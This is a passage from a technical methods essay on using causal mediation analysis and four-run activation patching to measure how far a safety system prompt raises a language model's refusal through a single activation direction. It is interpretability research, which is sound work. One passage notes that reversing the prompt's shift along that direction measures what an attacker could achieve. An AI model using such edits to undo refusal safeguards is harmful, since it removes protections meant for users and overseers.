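- a deactivated path also leads from W to the outcome

For a single mediator, this means that the prompt changes W, and W then affects refusal both through the projection and around it. Writing W into the counterfactual shows the problem:

Y(1, M(0)) = Y(1, W(1), M(0, W(0)))

W must take the value it has with the prompt on the route around the projection, and the value it has without the prompt on the route through the projection. No unedited run of the model contains both values. Variables like W, which lie on both routes, are common in transformers because of residual connections.

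Recording W does not solve the problem, although adding covariates is the usual remedy for confounding. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) explains that a researcher can recover the effects by assuming more about how the variables behave. If all the relationships are linear, for example, the prompt changes W by the same amount for every request, so W(1) can be worked out from W(0). A researcher can instead assume that the prompt's direct effect on each request is the same at every projection. According to Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, an analyst may adjust for confounders that the treatment changes, but then has to assume that the treatment and the mediator do not interact. A safety prompt that tells a model how to act on its own suspicion would violate that assumption.

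### Independence across worlds

Pearl's condition can fail even without a recanting witness. It requires Y(1, m), the response with the prompt, to be independent of M(0), the projection without the prompt. Statisticians call this cross-world independence because the two quantities belong to incompatible situations.

Andrews and Didelez illustrate the failure with knee replacement surgery. An investigator wants to know how much of the surgery's effect on quality of life passes through walking speed. Suppose a genetic marker damages knee joints and worsens scarring. Without surgery, the marker slows walking, but there are no surgical scars. With surgery, the artificial joint protects walking speed, but the scars reduce quality of life. The marker therefore doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life in either group. But it lowers both walking speed without surgery, M(0), and quality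 of life with surgery at a given walking speed, Y(1, m), so the two are related.

A safety prompt could create the same pattern. Suppose a fictional framing lowers the projection when there is no prompt. The prompt removes this effect by telling the model to assess fiction like any other request, but it also contains a rule about how to answer novelists. Fiction then affects the projection only in unprompted runs, and affects the response by another route only in prompted runs. Separate analyses of the two sets of runs would find no confounding.

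An experiment that randomized both the treatment and the mediator would not reveal the problem either. In a similar case that Robins and colleagues construct from two hypothetical studies of a river blindness drug, an analyst could randomly assign every combination of the two, find no sign of confounding, and still get the wrong direct effect from the mediation formula.

The disagreement over cross-world independence comes from two readings of the same causal diagram. In Pearl's model, each variable is a function of its causes and an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another, so cross-world independence follows from the arrows. In Robins's model, the diagram implies independence only among quantities that could occur together under one intervention, so the same arrows don't determine the natural effects. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes a field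 roughly divided into "skeptics" and "advocates" over this point.

Andrews and Didelez also simulated how large the error could be, using 327,680 combinations of parameters for the surgery example. With a yes-or-no outcome and plausible parameters, the formula missed the true direct effect by at most 0.04. The relative error could still reach almost 70%, because the effect was small. With a continuous outcome, the error reached about three residual standard deviations. Errors were largest when treatment, mediator and marker interacted strongly. These figures are specific to the example, but ordinary confounding by harmfulness is probably the more urgent concern for someone who has only measured activations.

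### What the data establish without these assumptions

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto calculated what remains if a researcher has randomised the treatment and assumes nothing else. For a binary mediator and a binary outcome, the total indirect effect cannot be lower than the largest of these:

- −Pr(Y = 0 | T = 1)
- −Pr(M = 1 | T = 0) − Pr(Y = 0, M = 1 | T = 1)
- −Pr(M = 0 | T = 0) − Pr(Y = 0, M = 0 | T = 1)

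It cannot be higher than the smallest of these:

- Pr(Y = 1 | T = 1)
- Pr(M = 1 | T = 0) + Pr(Y = 1, M = 1 | T = 1)
- Pr(M = 0 | T = 0) + Pr(Y = 1, M = 0 | T = 1)

No expression in the first list can be positive and none in the second can be negative, so the range always includes zero. So do the bounds on the pure indirect effect. Both include zero because the same data could always have come from a model in which the projection has no influence on refusal and something like harmfulness produces the entire association between them. More requests would make the estimated bounds more precise but would not rule out that possibility.

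In the example with blatant and borderline requests, the bounds run from −32 to +60 points, while the formula without harmfulness gave 20 and the true effect was zero. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto work through a simulated example based on an experiment about news coverage of immigration, with anxiety as the mediator and opposition to immigration as the outcome. The total indirect effect was 0.301, with bounds from −0.175 to 0.825, and the pure indirect effect was −0.045, with bounds from −0.642 to 0.359. Before any experiment, each effect could have been anywhere between −1 and 1, so randomising the treatment halved that range but did not reveal the sign.

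With a language model, a researcher can narrow these bounds by running the same request with and without the prompt and observing both M(0) and M(1). If the projection does not change, that request has no indirect effect. Suppose that in the example the prompt never lowers a projection. It then raises the projection on 40% of all requests, and the prompted model refuses four fifths of these, or 32% of the total. Undoing the shift could at most turn all of these refusals into compliance, or turn compliance into refusal on the other 8%. The indirect effect therefore lies between −8 and +32 percentage points, so it could still be zero.

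### Why two separate effects do not make a mechanism

After showing that the prompt moves the projection, researchers often run a second experiment in which they steer the model along the same direction and show that this changes refusal. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto call this the causal-chain approach. It deals with confounding between the projection and refusal, because the experimenter sets the projection. But the prompt may move the projection on some requests, while the projection affects refusal on others.

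*Experimental Identification of Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2009) gives a counterexample. Applied to prompts, it has a projection that is either low (0) or high (1), and a high projection has the same effect on refusal with or without the prompt.

| Share of requests | Prompt's effect on the projection | Effect of a high projection on refusal | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
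| 30% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

On average, the prompt raises the projection and a high projection increases refusal, but the prompt's effect through the projection reduces refusal by 20 points. Each request's indirect effect is the product of its two effects, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Multiplying the two average effects along the causal chain gives only 0.04, and adding the covariance of −0.24 gives the actual indirect effect of −0.20.

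The argument does not need effects of opposite sign, so it holds even if a refusal direction is unlikely to reduce refusal on 40% of requests. If the prompt raises the projection on only one half of the requests and a high projection causes refusal only on the other half, both average effects are +0.5 and the indirect effect is zero. This could happen if the prompt mainly raised the projection on blatant requests that the model would refuse anyway.

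If neither effect is ever negative, large average effects guarantee a minimum indirect effect. For example, if the prompt raises the projection on 80% of requests and a high projection causes refusal on 70%, both are true of at least 80 + 70 − 100 = 50% of requests, so the indirect effect is at least 50 percentage points. If both averages are 50% or less, the two groups of requests may not overlap at all. Researchers who have run both experiments can therefore strengthen their case by reporting the two effects for each request. They must still assume that an artificial shift in the projection works like the one the prompt produces.

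### Replacing the cross-world effects

Some statisticians object to natural effects. To observe Y(1, M(0)) for a patient, an experimenter would have to withhold the treatment, record the mediator, and then give the treatment while holding the mediator at the recorded value. Robins and colleagues note that this is usually impossible because the first stage cannot be undone, except in the rare case of a valid crossover trial. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats cross-world independence as the stronger assumption because "no physical experiment can ensure it". The objection applies fully to a dataset of recorded activations. It applies less to a model that a researcher can reset and edit, which is why activation patching can be treated as a crossover experiment.

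One response is to estimate interventional effects instead. These replace each request's own M(s) with G(s), a random draw from the projections that requests with the same X have under treatment s. The interventional indirect effect is E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]. An experimenter could in principle carry out both conditions, and the definition remains usable when the treatment changes a confounder. If there is no such confounder, the mediation formula gives the same number as before, but that number is interpreted as an interventional effect.

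The interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when the projection mediates no effect of the prompt on any request. Suppose that on half the requests, the prompt raises the projection from low to high, but the model complies either way. On the other half, a high projection would cause refusal, but the projection stays low with or without the prompt. The prompt then changes no response. But if an experimenter shuffles the prompted projections across all requests, half the requests in the second group, or a quarter of all requests, receive a high projection and the model refuses them. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points.

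Miles (2022) proves in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that this measure can come arbitrarily close to +1/4 or −1/4 when no individual has an indirect effect. Drawing projections separately within each half would correct the example above, but Miles shows that this fails if the treatment changes the variable that separates the groups. The interventional direct and indirect effects also need not add up to the total effect. In the example, the prompt has no total effect, yet the interventional indirect effect is 25 points. Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen consider such cases extremely unusual. Miles replies that excluding them takes a further assumption, and that even then the measure can have the wrong sign. For prompts, the required mismatch is easy to imagine, since the requests whose projections move most need not be those where refusal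 is in doubt. Estimating interventional effects also still requires the absence of unmeasured confounding between projection and refusal, which is the main problem in a measurement-only study.

Separable effects are defined by changing the treatment instead of the mediator. Robins and colleagues use cigarettes as an example. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in smoke do not affect blood pressure. Smokers who switch to nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but remain exposed to the other toxins. Comparing them with people who quit gives the pure direct effect without setting anyone's blood pressure. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a trial can check the effect predicted from earlier data with the mediation formula.

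This approach works only if the treatment divides into two parts, one that affects refusal only through the projection and one that leaves the projection alone. A system prompt seems promising because a researcher can delete sentences and run what remains. Measuring activations can test whether the second part leaves the projection alone, but not whether the first affects refusal only through it. If no division of the prompt meets both requirements, the experiment still shows what each sentence contributes to refusal, which may be more useful to a developer, but it does not show how much of the prompt's effect passes through the direction.

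Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, keep the natural effects and look for conditions under which they describe a single world. Their method needs a marker that exists before treatment and determines what a binary mediator would be without treatment. In one of their examples, the treatment is chlorination, the mediator is contamination of tap water, and the marker is an upstream source of contamination. If contamination never occurs without the source, and always occurs with it when the water is not chlorinated, the marker equals M(0). The analyst can then use the observed marker in place of the counterfactual mediator. Nabi and Benkeser do not consider these conditions plausible in most settings. With a language model, a run without the prompt reveals M(0) directly, so the marker is readily available. The analyst still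 needs to know how the prompted model would respond to the same request with the projection at M(0). Measurement alone can show this only if some comparable prompted request has that projection for reasons unrelated to refusal.

In *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, the statistician Qingyuan Zhao imagines scientists studying a disease that a single mutation causes. A mediation analysis finds little effect through one protein, so they investigate another and find a substantial effect. They then design a drug that targets the pathway from the mutation to the second protein, and test it in a clinical trial. It was sensible for the scientists to ask which protein carries the mutation's effect, even though the mutation has no separable parts. Zhao suggests that they were thinking of intervening on the link between the mutation and the protein, rather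 than on either of them.

The example is a good answer to the objection that natural effects are meaningless, but it does not make them easier to estimate. Zhao agrees that a proof of identification is incomplete until researchers have justified its assumptions in the case at hand, and doubts that estimates of pure direct and indirect effects can be strong evidence by themselves. In the example, researchers use mediation analysis to choose the protein, then get their evidence from the trial. Researchers studying a safety prompt can likewise use recorded projections to choose which directions to edit, as long as they don't treat the ranking of directions as the result of the editing experiment.

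## Activation patching as a crossover experiment

A researcher who has only recorded activations has to infer how the prompted model would respond with its unprompted projection. An experimenter who can give the same subject both treatments can measure this kind of response. In the crossover design that Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto proposed in 2013, the experimenter randomly assigns each subject to the treatment or the control and records the mediator and the outcome. The experimenter then switches the subject to the other condition while holding the mediator at its value from the first period. This gives Y(0, M(0)) and then Y(1, M(0)) for subjects who start with the control, and Y(1, M(1)) and then Y(0, M(1)) for those who start with the treatment.

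If Y₁ and Y₂ are the outcomes in the two periods and T is the first-period treatment, then:

- total indirect effect = E[Y₁ | T = 1] − E[Y₂ | T = 0]
- pure indirect effect = E[Y₂ | T = 1] − E[Y₁ | T = 0]

These formulas hold if the first period has no lasting effect on the second, if the passage of time makes no difference on average, and if subjects respond to a mediator value in the same way whether the experimenter sets it or it arises naturally. Without those assumptions, the second period does not narrow the bounds, which are as wide as in a trial that randomises only the treatment.

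Crossover experiments are difficult to run on people. Imai and colleagues suggest one about job discrimination, in which researchers would send employers the real résumés of Black applicants, and then the same résumés under white-sounding names. The applicants' actual qualifications would stay the same, so the difference in callbacks would be a pure direct effect of perceived race. An employer might recognise a résumé the second time, so the two versions would go to different, randomly matched employers. In the published discussion of the paper, the statistician Fabrizia Mealli doubted most uses of these designs but found them most convincing in cases like this one, where nobody manipulates a human being directly. Experiments on language models don't manipulate a human being directly either.

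### Four runs for each request

In activation patching, a researcher saves an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If inserting one activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run makes "Paris" more likely, that activation carries information about the landmark.

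Many patches replace the whole output of a component, but a claim about a direction needs a narrower edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for a directional patch, which in the notation used here is

h′ = h_target + ((h_source − h_target) · d) d

Here h_target is the activation in the run that the researcher edits, and h_source is the matching activation in the other run. The patch replaces the target's projection onto d with the source's and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to d unchanged. In the earlier example, d was (0.6, 0.8) and the activation was (5, 10) without the prompt and (8, 9) with it. Patching the unprompted projection of 11 into the prompted run changes (8, 9) to (7.4, 8.2). The result is still far from (5, 10) because the prompt's other effects on the activation remain. Replacing the whole activation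 would have removed those effects too.

The crossover experiment then takes four runs for each request:

1. Run the model without the prompt. Save the projection at each chosen layer and position, and record the outcome, Y(0, M(0)).
2. Run it with the prompt. Save the same projections and record Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run it again without the prompt, but set each projection to its value from step 2. The outcome is Y(0, M(1)).
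4. Run it again with the prompt, but set each projection to its value from step 1. The outcome is Y(1, M(0)).

Subtracting the runs' results from one another gives the total effect, both indirect effects, the pure direct effect and the mediated interaction, for each request as well as on average. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual patching experiment as three runs, two unedited and one patched. Those three runs give only one of the two indirect effects, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a fourth to separate out the interaction.

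If the mediator covers several layers, the patch has to use the activation from the current run. An edit at layer 10 also changes the projection at layer 11, so a correction precomputed from the two unedited runs would set the layer 11 projection to the wrong value.

Goel and colleagues used a simpler version in their study of responses to suicidal thoughts. They calculated how much the clinicians' protocol lowered the refusal projection on average, then subtracted that amount at every token position in runs without the protocol and added it back in runs with the protocol. This avoids matching individual runs, but it does not hold any one disclosure at its own M(0) or M(1), which can change the result. For example, suppose the treatment shifts half the requests by 2 and the rest by 0, and a response changes only if the shift is at least 1.5. The natural shifts would change half the responses,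 while giving every request the average shift of 1 would change none.

### Which assumptions the four runs satisfy

*The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) lists the assumptions needed to estimate natural effects from observed data: consistency, positivity, and several forms of exchangeability (the absence of confounding), including cross-world independence. Patching changes the status of nearly all these assumptions.

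| Assumption | Status | Reason or check |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment is unrelated to the request | Met by construction | Every request runs with and without the prompt |
| No carry-over between runs | Met by construction, and testable | Weights stay fixed and each run starts afresh |
| Nothing confounds projection and outcome | Met by construction | The experimenter sets the projection |
| Cross-world independence | Not needed | A run produces Y(1, M(0)) |
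| No interaction | Not needed | The four runs measure it |
| Positivity | Not needed | The experimenter can set values that never arise with the prompt |
| Positions in the two runs correspond | Partly testable | Compare the tokens at matched positions |
| The treatment has one version | Testable | Repeat the runs with other wordings |
| Consistency | In doubt | A run patched with its own values tests only those values |

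In a crossover experiment on people, subjects' memory of the first period can affect their behavior in the second. A model retains nothing between runs unless the software stores it. Imai and colleagues suggest partly testing for carry-over by leaving the mediator alone for some subjects in the second period and comparing their outcomes with first-period outcomes. The equivalent for a model is to repeat an unedited run after the patched runs and check that the result is the same.

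Caching is the most likely source of error. To save time, software often stores the attention data (keys and values) for text the model has already processed. If step 4 reuses the cache from step 2, the model never reprocesses the request, so the patch has no effect on it. If a later unedited run reuses the cache from step 4, the edit carries over. Clearing the cache between runs prevents both errors. The timing of the patch within a run also matters. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) applies the patch before the layer computes its attention and cache, so that the change can affect later positions.

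Steps 2 and 4 use the same request and prompt and differ only in the projection at the point of the edit, so a difference in refusal cannot be due to one request being more harmful than another. The recanting witness W is no longer an obstacle either, because step 4 combines W(1) and W(0), which no unedited run does. The earlier layers are in their prompted state and influence the reply by every other route, while the projection has the value those layers produced without the prompt.

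Imai and colleagues also analysed a parallel design, in which half the subjects receive a random treatment and the other half receive both a random treatment and a random mediator value. For a model, this would mean steering the projection to arbitrary values with and without the prompt. Calculating the indirect effect from this design requires assuming that the treatment and mediator don't interact in any individual subject. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which interactions cancel on average, and the formula gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1. Without the assumption, the parallel design still narrowed the bounds on the total indirect effect in their immigration example to between 0.090 and 0.693, which establishes that the effect is positive but leaves its size uncertain. A researcher who can rerun the same request can avoid that much uncertainty by using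 a crossover design.

Positivity is unnecessary for a similar reason. Even if prompted projections never fall below 7, step 4 can set one to 4, so no regression has to extrapolate. But this may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, so the assumption in doubt becomes consistency instead of positivity.

In the discussion of the 2013 paper, the statistician Vanessa Didelez said that the crossover design comes close to observing Y(t, M(t′)), though only under its untestable assumption. Donald Rubin, another statistician, objected that the notation is ill defined if different ways of changing the mediator lead to different outcomes. The main assumption still in doubt with patching is that the outcome does not depend on how the mediator is changed. For example, rewording a request and adding a multiple of d might lower the projection equally but affect refusal differently.

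### Matching positions when the prompt adds tokens

If a safety prompt adds m tokens before the request, token i of the unprompted run corresponds to token i + m of the prompted run. With a 200-token prompt, for example, the projection at position 5 of the unprompted run belongs at position 205 of the prompted run.

The safety prompt's own tokens have no counterpart in the unprompted run, so they have no M(0). The simplest solution is to leave them unpatched, but later tokens can still attend to them. Any influence that passes through the projection at the safety prompt's tokens then counts as part of the direct effect. A small indirect effect would therefore show only that little influence passes through the projection at the patched positions.

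Some studies avoid the problem by choosing inputs of equal length. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge whether an image and a question are safe together. For patches at individual text tokens, it kept only pairs of questions that had the same number of tokens and differed at exactly one. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, applied a similar filter and kept 168 sets. For a safety prompt, the closest equivalent is to use a neutral prompt of the same token length as the baseline. Every token then has a counterpart and the request stays in the same place, but the total effect becomes the difference between the safety prompt and the neutral one. A developer who currently uses no system prompt may care more about the comparison with no prompt. The words of the two prompts still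 do not correspond, so pairing their tokens is a convention.

If the texts differ in length at several places, a researcher can align them at shared landmarks. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses section headings as landmarks and interpolates between them, which keeps corresponding sections aligned but can pair unrelated words. The tokens that the chat format inserts after the user's request are easier to align because, as *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes, their positions counted back from the end are the same for prompts of any length.

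Software may make this choice without warning the user. The patching function in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, cuts the source to the target's length and copies activations from the first position onwards. That suits two replies to the same question. If only the target began with a safety prompt, the function would copy the request's activations onto the safety prompt's tokens.

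The best position also depends on the layer. In all three models that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues studied, patching the changed word or image region altered the verdict at earlier layers, while patching the final input token did so only at later layers. A researcher who patches the final token at an early layer and finds no effect may have patched it before the information arrived there. Patching every position avoids that mistake. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* rejects this for whole activations, because replacing the entire residual stream at every position of a layer reproduces the source run. A directional patch at every position is still informative because it changes only the component along d.

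The prompted and unprompted replies soon contain different words, so their positions no longer correspond. A researcher can restrict the patch to the input, or give both runs the same fixed continuation and measure how far they diverge, as *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* does with six tokens.

### Random sampling and different wordings

Models usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so the same request can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in the next. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time in all four conditions, so every effect is zero. With one reply per condition, the first two runs will still differ half the time. The estimated interaction combines four independent outcomes, each with a variance of 0.25, so its variance is 1 and its standard deviation is 100 percentage points. Averaging 100 replies per condition reduces the standard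 deviation to 10 points. A single difference, such as the total effect, has a standard deviation of about 7 points with the same number of replies, so an experiment just large enough to detect the prompt's effect may be too small to split that effect into direct and mediated parts.

Some outcomes can be measured without sampling. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues asked the model for a verdict of "Yes" or "No" and calculated the probability of each from its output scores. Refusal can be measured similarly, using the probability of phrases that commonly open refusals, although a reply that begins with an apology may still go on to help.

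If the outcome requires complete replies, a researcher can start all four runs from the same random seed. The runs then make the same random draws, so they differ only where the probabilities differ enough to change a token. This reduces noise, though the benefit fades once the replies diverge. Sharing seeds leaves the average effects unchanged but alters how often a particular pair of replies agrees, which depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. To study differences between requests, it is therefore better to use each request's refusal probability, estimated from many replies, than the results of single seeds.

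Sampling can also bias results when researchers select requests by their outcome. Goel and colleagues tested interventions on a set that included every disclosure a model had refused at baseline. Some of those refusals would have happened by chance, so the refusal rate would probably have fallen on a second attempt even without an intervention. To remove this bias, they compared the edited replies with new unmodified replies generated under identical settings.

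The treatment itself may also vary. Rubin pointed out that potential outcomes are well defined only if a treatment has no hidden versions that would produce different results. One fixed prompt meets this condition, but "a safety prompt" does not, because developers could write the same instructions in many ways. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) shows how much variation between versions can matter. Chen placed soft prefixes (short sequences of trained vectors) before logic questions to change a model's answers. Eight trained prefixes changed 85.4% of the targeted answers to one type of question. Resampling only the questions gave a 95% interval of 79.2% to 91.7% for those eight prefixes. Resampling the prefixes too widened the interval to between 60.4% and 100%, which applies to prefixes trained in the same way. To support a general claim about safety prompts, a researcher should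 likewise repeat the four runs with several wordings and include the variation between them in the uncertainty.

### Checking the patch

Patching a run with its own projections should leave the output scores unchanged, apart from tiny rounding differences. When source and target are the same, (h_source − h_target) · d = 0, so the formula returns the original activation. If the scores do change, the code may be saving the projection at one point in the layer and inserting it at another, or mixing up token positions. Researchers should run this check both with and without the prompt, since an error in counting tokens may appear in only one of the two cases.

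A self-patch cannot detect every mistake. If d accidentally has length 2 instead of 1, the difference is still zero and the check passes, but a patch between different runs would move the dot product with d four times as far as it should. Measuring the projection again after the edit and comparing it with the source value catches this. A self-patch also doesn't test the matching between inputs of different lengths. Printing the tokens at matched positions and confirming that they are the same does. Finally, a self-patch compares the edited and natural outcomes only at the projection the run already had, so it cannot establish consistency at any other value.

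Control patches help to interpret a result that passes these checks. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests groups of attention heads. As controls, it repeats each patch with a source prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, and again with randomly chosen heads. For a safety prompt, the equivalent controls are to use the projection from another request and to make an equally large edit along a random direction. If another request's projection works just as well, the effect probably comes from a general shift rather than anything specific to the request. If a random direction works just as well, the model may be reacting to the disturbance itself.

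### Noising and denoising

Researchers who use patching have their own names for steps 3 and 4. They call the input that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Heimersheim and Nanda define denoising as patching from the clean run into the corrupted one to see what restores the behaviour, and noising as patching from the corrupted run into the clean one to see what breaks it. If the safety prompt makes the clean run, the correspondence is exact:

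| Patch | Outcome it produces | Effect it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising: prompted projection into the unprompted run | Y(0, M(1)) | Pure indirect effect |
| Noising: unprompted projection into the prompted run | Y(1, M(0)) | Total indirect effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between denoising and noising with AND and OR gates, which match the two threshold cases from earlier. Denoising only one input cannot restore a behaviour that needs both, and noising only one input cannot break a behaviour that needs either one. Heimersheim and Nanda say denoising tests whether activations are sufficient and noising tests whether they are necessary, and warn that neither result implies the other.

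The two methods can disagree considerably in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used both to rank attention heads by importance. On a grammar task where the clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On tasks with less similar prompts it fell as low as 0.10 in one model. They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction for smooth outcome measures:

|mediated interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × maximum curvature

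Here δ_M is the change in the mediator's contribution to the residual stream, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the mediator, and the curvature measures how far the outcome departs from a linear response. A safety prompt can add whole paragraphs to the input, so δ_B is unlikely to be small. Noising and denoising will therefore probably give different results for safety prompts, and researchers should report both.

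Backup mechanisms make noising results harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components made up for about 70% of the effect of a disabled component. If a model responded in the same way to a restored projection, the total indirect effect would be only 30% of what the shift normally contributes. It would still correctly measure what an attacker could achieve by reversing the shift, but it would understate the shift's role in an undisturbed run.

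### How far the results reach

Mueller and colleagues propose causal mediation analysis as a common theory for interpretability, because most studies in the field use their own evaluations and are hard to compare. In their scheme, any part of a network can be a mediator, and its indirect effect is the change in some measure when a researcher sets it to a counterfactual value. This value may come from another input, an average or a constant such as zero, and they acknowledge that the choice strongly affects which components appear important. For a safety prompt, the choice also determines whether the result measures an effect of the prompt. Setting the prompted run's projection to M(0) gives the total indirect effect, whereas setting it to zero gives Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, 0), which can be large even if the prompt never moved the projection. Both count as indirect effects in the general scheme,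 so the shared vocabulary makes studies comparable only if researchers also report the counterfactual value and the run in which they inserted it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more cautious, although Aaron Mueller is an author of both papers. They use Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other on average, and what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. They say patching answers the second kind. In their example, intervening on activations supports the claim that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found "the" refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly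 half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This was a pilot audit that classified verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it measures how researchers word their claims, not how often the claims are wrong.

Assigning a value to Y(1, M(0)) for a single request is a third-level claim, and Joshi and colleagues consider most such claims unverifiable. For claims about people, the main obstacle is that unobserved circumstances differ between one occasion and the next. In a model with fixed weights, a fixed input and a fixed random seed, nothing relevant differs between step 2 and step 4 except the edit. Joshi and colleagues accept that an experiment can show that an intervention would have caused refusal in a particular run, but they leave open when patching gives the same result as a true counterfactual in a transformer. For a safety prompt, this is again the question of consistency,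 which asks whether a prompted model whose projection the researcher has set to 11 behaves like one whose projection reached 11 without the edit.

Their warning about sufficiency and necessity applies most directly to studies that patch only one way, and they recommend patching both ways, as the four runs do. Neither test shows that the direction is unique. Even if undoing the shift along one direction removed every refusal that the prompt had added, undoing it along another could have the same effect, because two steps in one causal chain can each be necessary. The experiment therefore supports a specific claim, such as that reversing one prompt's shift along one direction, at stated layers and positions, removed 30 of the 65 points by which the prompt had raised refusal on a given set of requests.

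## When a patched activation differs from a natural one

Patching a prompted run with its unprompted projection gives Y(1, M(0)) only if the projection has the same effect when an experimenter sets it as when it arises naturally. Imai and colleagues write that the importance of this consistency assumption "cannot be overstated". If it fails, the experiment still measures the effect of manipulating the mediator but provides no information about how the treatment works. The assumption is harder to satisfy when changing the mediator takes a strong intervention. In one of their examples, researchers use magnetic pulses to alter activity in a brain region, and consistency requires that the subjects don't know whether the device is stimulating them.

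In a language model, the difficulty instead arises because a directional patch recreates only one number, the projection. Many activations share a projection of 11, and the patched one may combine it with other values that never accompany it in an unedited run. A patch that recreated every activation of a natural run would satisfy consistency automatically, because later layers compute the same output from the same activations, however they arose.

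Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, construct a case in which patching in such a combination produces the expected output for the wrong reason. A layer takes four numbers and computes the first minus the second, plus the average of the third and fourth. In natural runs the first two are always equal, so they cancel. One run has the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and an output of 1, and another has (3, 3, −1, −1) and an output of −1. Patching only the second number from the second run into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with an output of −1. This matches the second run's output exactly, so the second number seems to explain the whole difference, even though the first number cancels it in every natural run. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

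### Why patches leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues also prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce unnatural activations for almost any shape of natural region. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around a centre c, and c + u and c + v are two of them. Patching the second coordinate of c + v into c + u gives a point whose squared distance from the centre is u₁² + v₂². If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original points lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge.

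In any number of dimensions, all such patches stay inside the natural region only if every coordinate can take any of its natural values regardless of the others. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes has this property. For a directional patch, one axis is d, and every natural projection onto d must be able to occur with every natural value of the perpendicular part, which is the positivity condition in geometric form. The proof guarantees that some pairs of activations give an unnatural result, but it doesn't establish whether a particular pair does or how much the difference matters.

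To see how common the problem is in practice, Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of edit in language models:

- adding a difference between two average activations
- replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features
- swapping values within a subspace that an algorithm had learned to match to a variable in a task

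Grant and colleagues compared edited activations with the natural ones each edit was meant to imitate, using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points must be moved to turn it into another. All three methods produced activations further from the natural distribution than a natural comparison set was, even where the edits had the intended effect on behaviour. They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because a difference can be harmless.

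### Harmless and pernicious differences

A difference between a patched activation and a natural one is harmless if it doesn't change anything that matters for the claim. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the edit introduces an error v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is unchanged. An error can also leave the combined output of all the remaining layers unchanged. For example, if those layers used only the sign of a projection, a positive value that was unusual given the rest of the activation would have the same effect as a typical one.

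Grant and colleagues call a difference pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural activations leave inactive. Their example is a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three outputs is above zero. There are two natural examples of each class. The edit adds the average difference between classes A and B to each example of class B:

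| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first example, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second example, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the output for both class B examples to class A, so judged by behaviour alone it succeeds completely. It works through unit 3 in the first example, although no natural input activates that unit, and through unit 1 in the second, as a natural input might. Researchers usually compute refusal directions from the same kind of average difference, so steering a harmless request towards refusal could also work either through units that natural inputs use or through units they never activate.

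An unnatural edit can also have effects that don't show up in a test set. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context input to the network. Without the edit, the network never chooses class C when the context input is below 1. After the first edit, it chooses class A when the context input is below 0.75 and class C above that, so a researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the change. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their edits depart from natural activations and to repeat the edits in varied contexts.

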